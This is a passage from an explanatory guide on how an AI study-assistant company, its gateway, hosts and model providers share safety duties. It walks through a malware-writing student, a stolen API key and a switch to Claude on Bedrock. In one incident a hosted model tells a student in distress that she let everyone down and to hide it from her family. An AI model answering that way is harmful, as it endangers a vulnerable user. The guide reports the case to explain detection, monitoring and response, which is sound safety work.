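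The gateway may not be able to tell from the report whether the student uses other products. His requests came through the company's server, so the gateway never saw his network address, and another app would give him a different ID. A shared block would need some other clue, such as the address of the server that collects the passwords.

If the company had kept conversations for only a week, it could have missed the pattern. An employee would have seen three or four ordinary-looking exercises and probably restored the student's access. Without the count for each student, the first person to notice, weeks later, might have been someone whose passwords he had stolen.

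Pausing programming help overnight is unfair to an honest student on a security course, who will trigger the classifier often. The company can reduce the harm by leaving the rest of the assistant available and asking the student which course the work is for. It can then use a higher threshold for students on that course.

### A harmful answer to a student in distress

At 23:50 on a Tuesday, a student who has failed an exam asks for help with statistics and adds that she can't see the point of going on. The company's request classifier misses the remark among the formulas. Host B's answer agrees that she has let everyone down and advises her not to tell her family.

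To keep the assistant fast, the company checks answers just after displaying them. At 23:51 its classifier flags the answer, and the app replaces it with a message that staff and a counsellor wrote in advance. The message gives the number of a crisis line and the university's counselling service. The app also alerts the person on call.

By 00:05 that employee has read the conversation and written to the student. If she appeared to be in immediate danger, the employee would call the emergency services, but the company may know only her email address and university. The company therefore needs to arrange an out-of-hours contact at each university before launch.

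The employee then has to find out whether other students are at risk. The gateway's record of the request includes the host's name and the identifier the host gave the request. At 00:30 the employee removes the personal details and sends the conversation to each host 40 times. Host A gives one harmful answer and Host B gives nine. If the hosts behaved identically, a gap that large would occur about once in 70 such tests. At 01:00 the employee takes Host B off the list, and all requests go to Host A.

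On Wednesday morning the company reports the problem through the gateway. At 15:00 Host B replies that it updated its serving software on Sunday, and it restores the old version. The company also tells the publisher, because even Host A gave one harmful answer. The company probably faces no legal deadline, since a study assistant that only explains material is unlikely to be a high-risk system in the EU.

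The company's classifier detected the harm first, and only because it checked answers. If the company had screened only requests, it would have learned of the harm from the student or a friend, possibly days later. Without the host's name in its log, the company might have blamed the model and left Host B serving other students until the next weekly test.

The student could read the answer for one minute. The company could prevent this by holding back every answer until the classifier has finished. This would delay answers slightly for everyone, but the delay is worth it for a product that students use late at night before exams.

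Distress flags should never count towards suspension. A psychology student writing about depression will set off many of them, and a person who needs help shouldn't lose their account for asking for it. The right response to a distress flag is to show the user where to get support, which does little harm when the flag is wrong.

### A stolen key

On Saturday an employee accidentally publishes the company's gateway key along with some code. The mistake is common. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* reports that tens of thousands of keys are publicly exposed. KeyDrop, a project by the security researcher Silas Cutler, looks for these keys and tries to tell the companies that issued them, but has had trouble reaching some of them. OpenAI disables its own keys immediately when it detects them in public.

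The company limits the key to $150 a day, and students normally spend about $60 of that. Strangers start using the key at 22:00 UTC, when students have spent $55, and spend about $100 an hour.

| Time (UTC) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | Strangers begin sending requests. |
| 22:57 | Spending reaches $150, and the gateway rejects every request on the key, including the students'. |
| 23:00 | The company's hourly check finds requests with no known student ID and alerts the person on call. |
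| 23:10 | The employee deletes the key and creates a new one. |
| 23:20 | The assistant works again. |
| 23:30 | The company reports the theft to the gateway and asks it to tell the hosts. |

The company notices first, and OpenRouter's terms require it to tell the gateway promptly. It also has to pay the $95 the strangers spent, because the terms hold customers liable for use of their keys "whether or not authorized", unless OpenRouter's breach directly caused the unauthorized use.

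Deleting the key quickly matters even after the limit has stopped the thieves. OpenRouter's daily limits reset at midnight UTC, so the thieves could have spent another $150 by 01:30. With no limit and automatic credit purchases turned on, they could have spent $1,100 by 09:00 on Sunday. A company can normally avoid interrupting service by installing a new key before deleting the old one, but during a theft it should accept a short outage.

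The student IDs also help here. The strangers' requests carry no ID, so they share the account's default identity at the hosts, and a host can block that identity without blocking the students. This protection fails if the strangers add IDs of their own, or if a host asks the gateway to suspend the whole company.

The company could also have used separate keys for development, testing and the live product, as Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* recommends. If the employee had then published a testing key with a $5 limit, the thieves could have spent only $5, and the students could have kept using the assistant. If the gateway can restrict keys to certain network addresses, the live key should work only from the company's servers.

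Without the hourly check, students' complaints would probably have been the first sign. On a Saturday night, nobody might have read them until morning.

### Switching to a closed model

Suppose the company replaces the open-weight model with Claude Fable 5.2, bought through Amazon Bedrock. The gateway and the two hosts disappear from the table, and AWS and Anthropic take their places. These cells change:

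| Duty | Open-weight model | Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Screen requests and answers | The company leads; nobody else has promised to screen | AWS's automated checks also run; the company still leads on distress |
| Detect patterns | Only the company can read sessions together | AWS can too, for 30 days |
| Suspend a user | The company leads; the hosts can help if they receive an ID | The company leads, probably alone |
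| Suspend the app | Gateway | AWS |
| Withdraw a model version | The publisher can only advise | Anthropic can withdraw it everywhere |
| Keep logs | The company leads; the gateway keeps routing records | AWS also keeps the text for 30 days |
| Warn the other parties | The gateway forwards messages | AWS emails the address on the account |

The company still has to identify students itself, and it still has to report what it finds.

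The developer's column changes most. The Apache licence set no rules on use, but AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* binds the company to Anthropic's *Usage Policy* when it buys Claude through Bedrock. The policy also expressly covers people who use products built on Claude, so the company should put those rules in its own terms.

The gain in monitoring depends on which Claude model the company buys and from whom. On Bedrock, AWS stores no text for Claude Opus 4.8, so only the company could have caught the malware student. On DigitalOcean, Anthropic deletes most Claude customers' text after each answer but may run its own classifiers on it, according to DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy*. Customers who use Fable there also have to accept 30 days of storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic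 expected this rule to be unpopular and a risk to its business. The study company would have to explain the storage to its students.

The swap would affect some incidents more than others. AWS might notice the malware student, though it would have to pick out his sessions from a single account's traffic and link them. The distressed student would still depend on the same classifier and person on call. A stolen key would again let strangers spend the company's money, so the spending limits and the hourly check would have to move to AWS.

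A marketplace's automatic checks can also cut off the whole app. In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, Alvarez (2025) told a Microsoft forum that Azure had blocked his whole service for a possible policy violation. He was confident there had been no violation, but mentioned that medical students on his platform might upload material with explicit medical terms. He had expected Azure to refuse only the offending request. In another customer's case, Varshney (2026), a Microsoft forum moderator, confirmed that the abuse detection system had deliberately blocked the resource. Repeated or very frequent requests can trigger such a block.

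A study assistant sends many requests, and its content includes a lot of anatomy. The company should therefore test a second model from another seller and keep it ready as a backup. It should also watch the email address on its AWS account for questions about misuse.

### Questions for judging a division

These questions apply to any table of duties, including one that a supplier has drawn up:

1. Can the party that leads each duty see what it needs, and can it act without cutting off innocent people?
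2. Which clause or law obliges it to act? A supplier that "may" screen requests hasn't agreed to screen any.
3. If requests for one user go to several hosts, who can read them together?
4. Who answers at 23:00 on a Saturday, and how quickly?
5. If the leading party is careless, or is itself the abuser, who would find out?
6. How long does each party keep its records, and is that longer than the slowest likely incident?
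7. Which cells change if the company switches its model, host or settings, and who will update the table?
8. If you remove one step and replay an incident, who notices next, and how much later?
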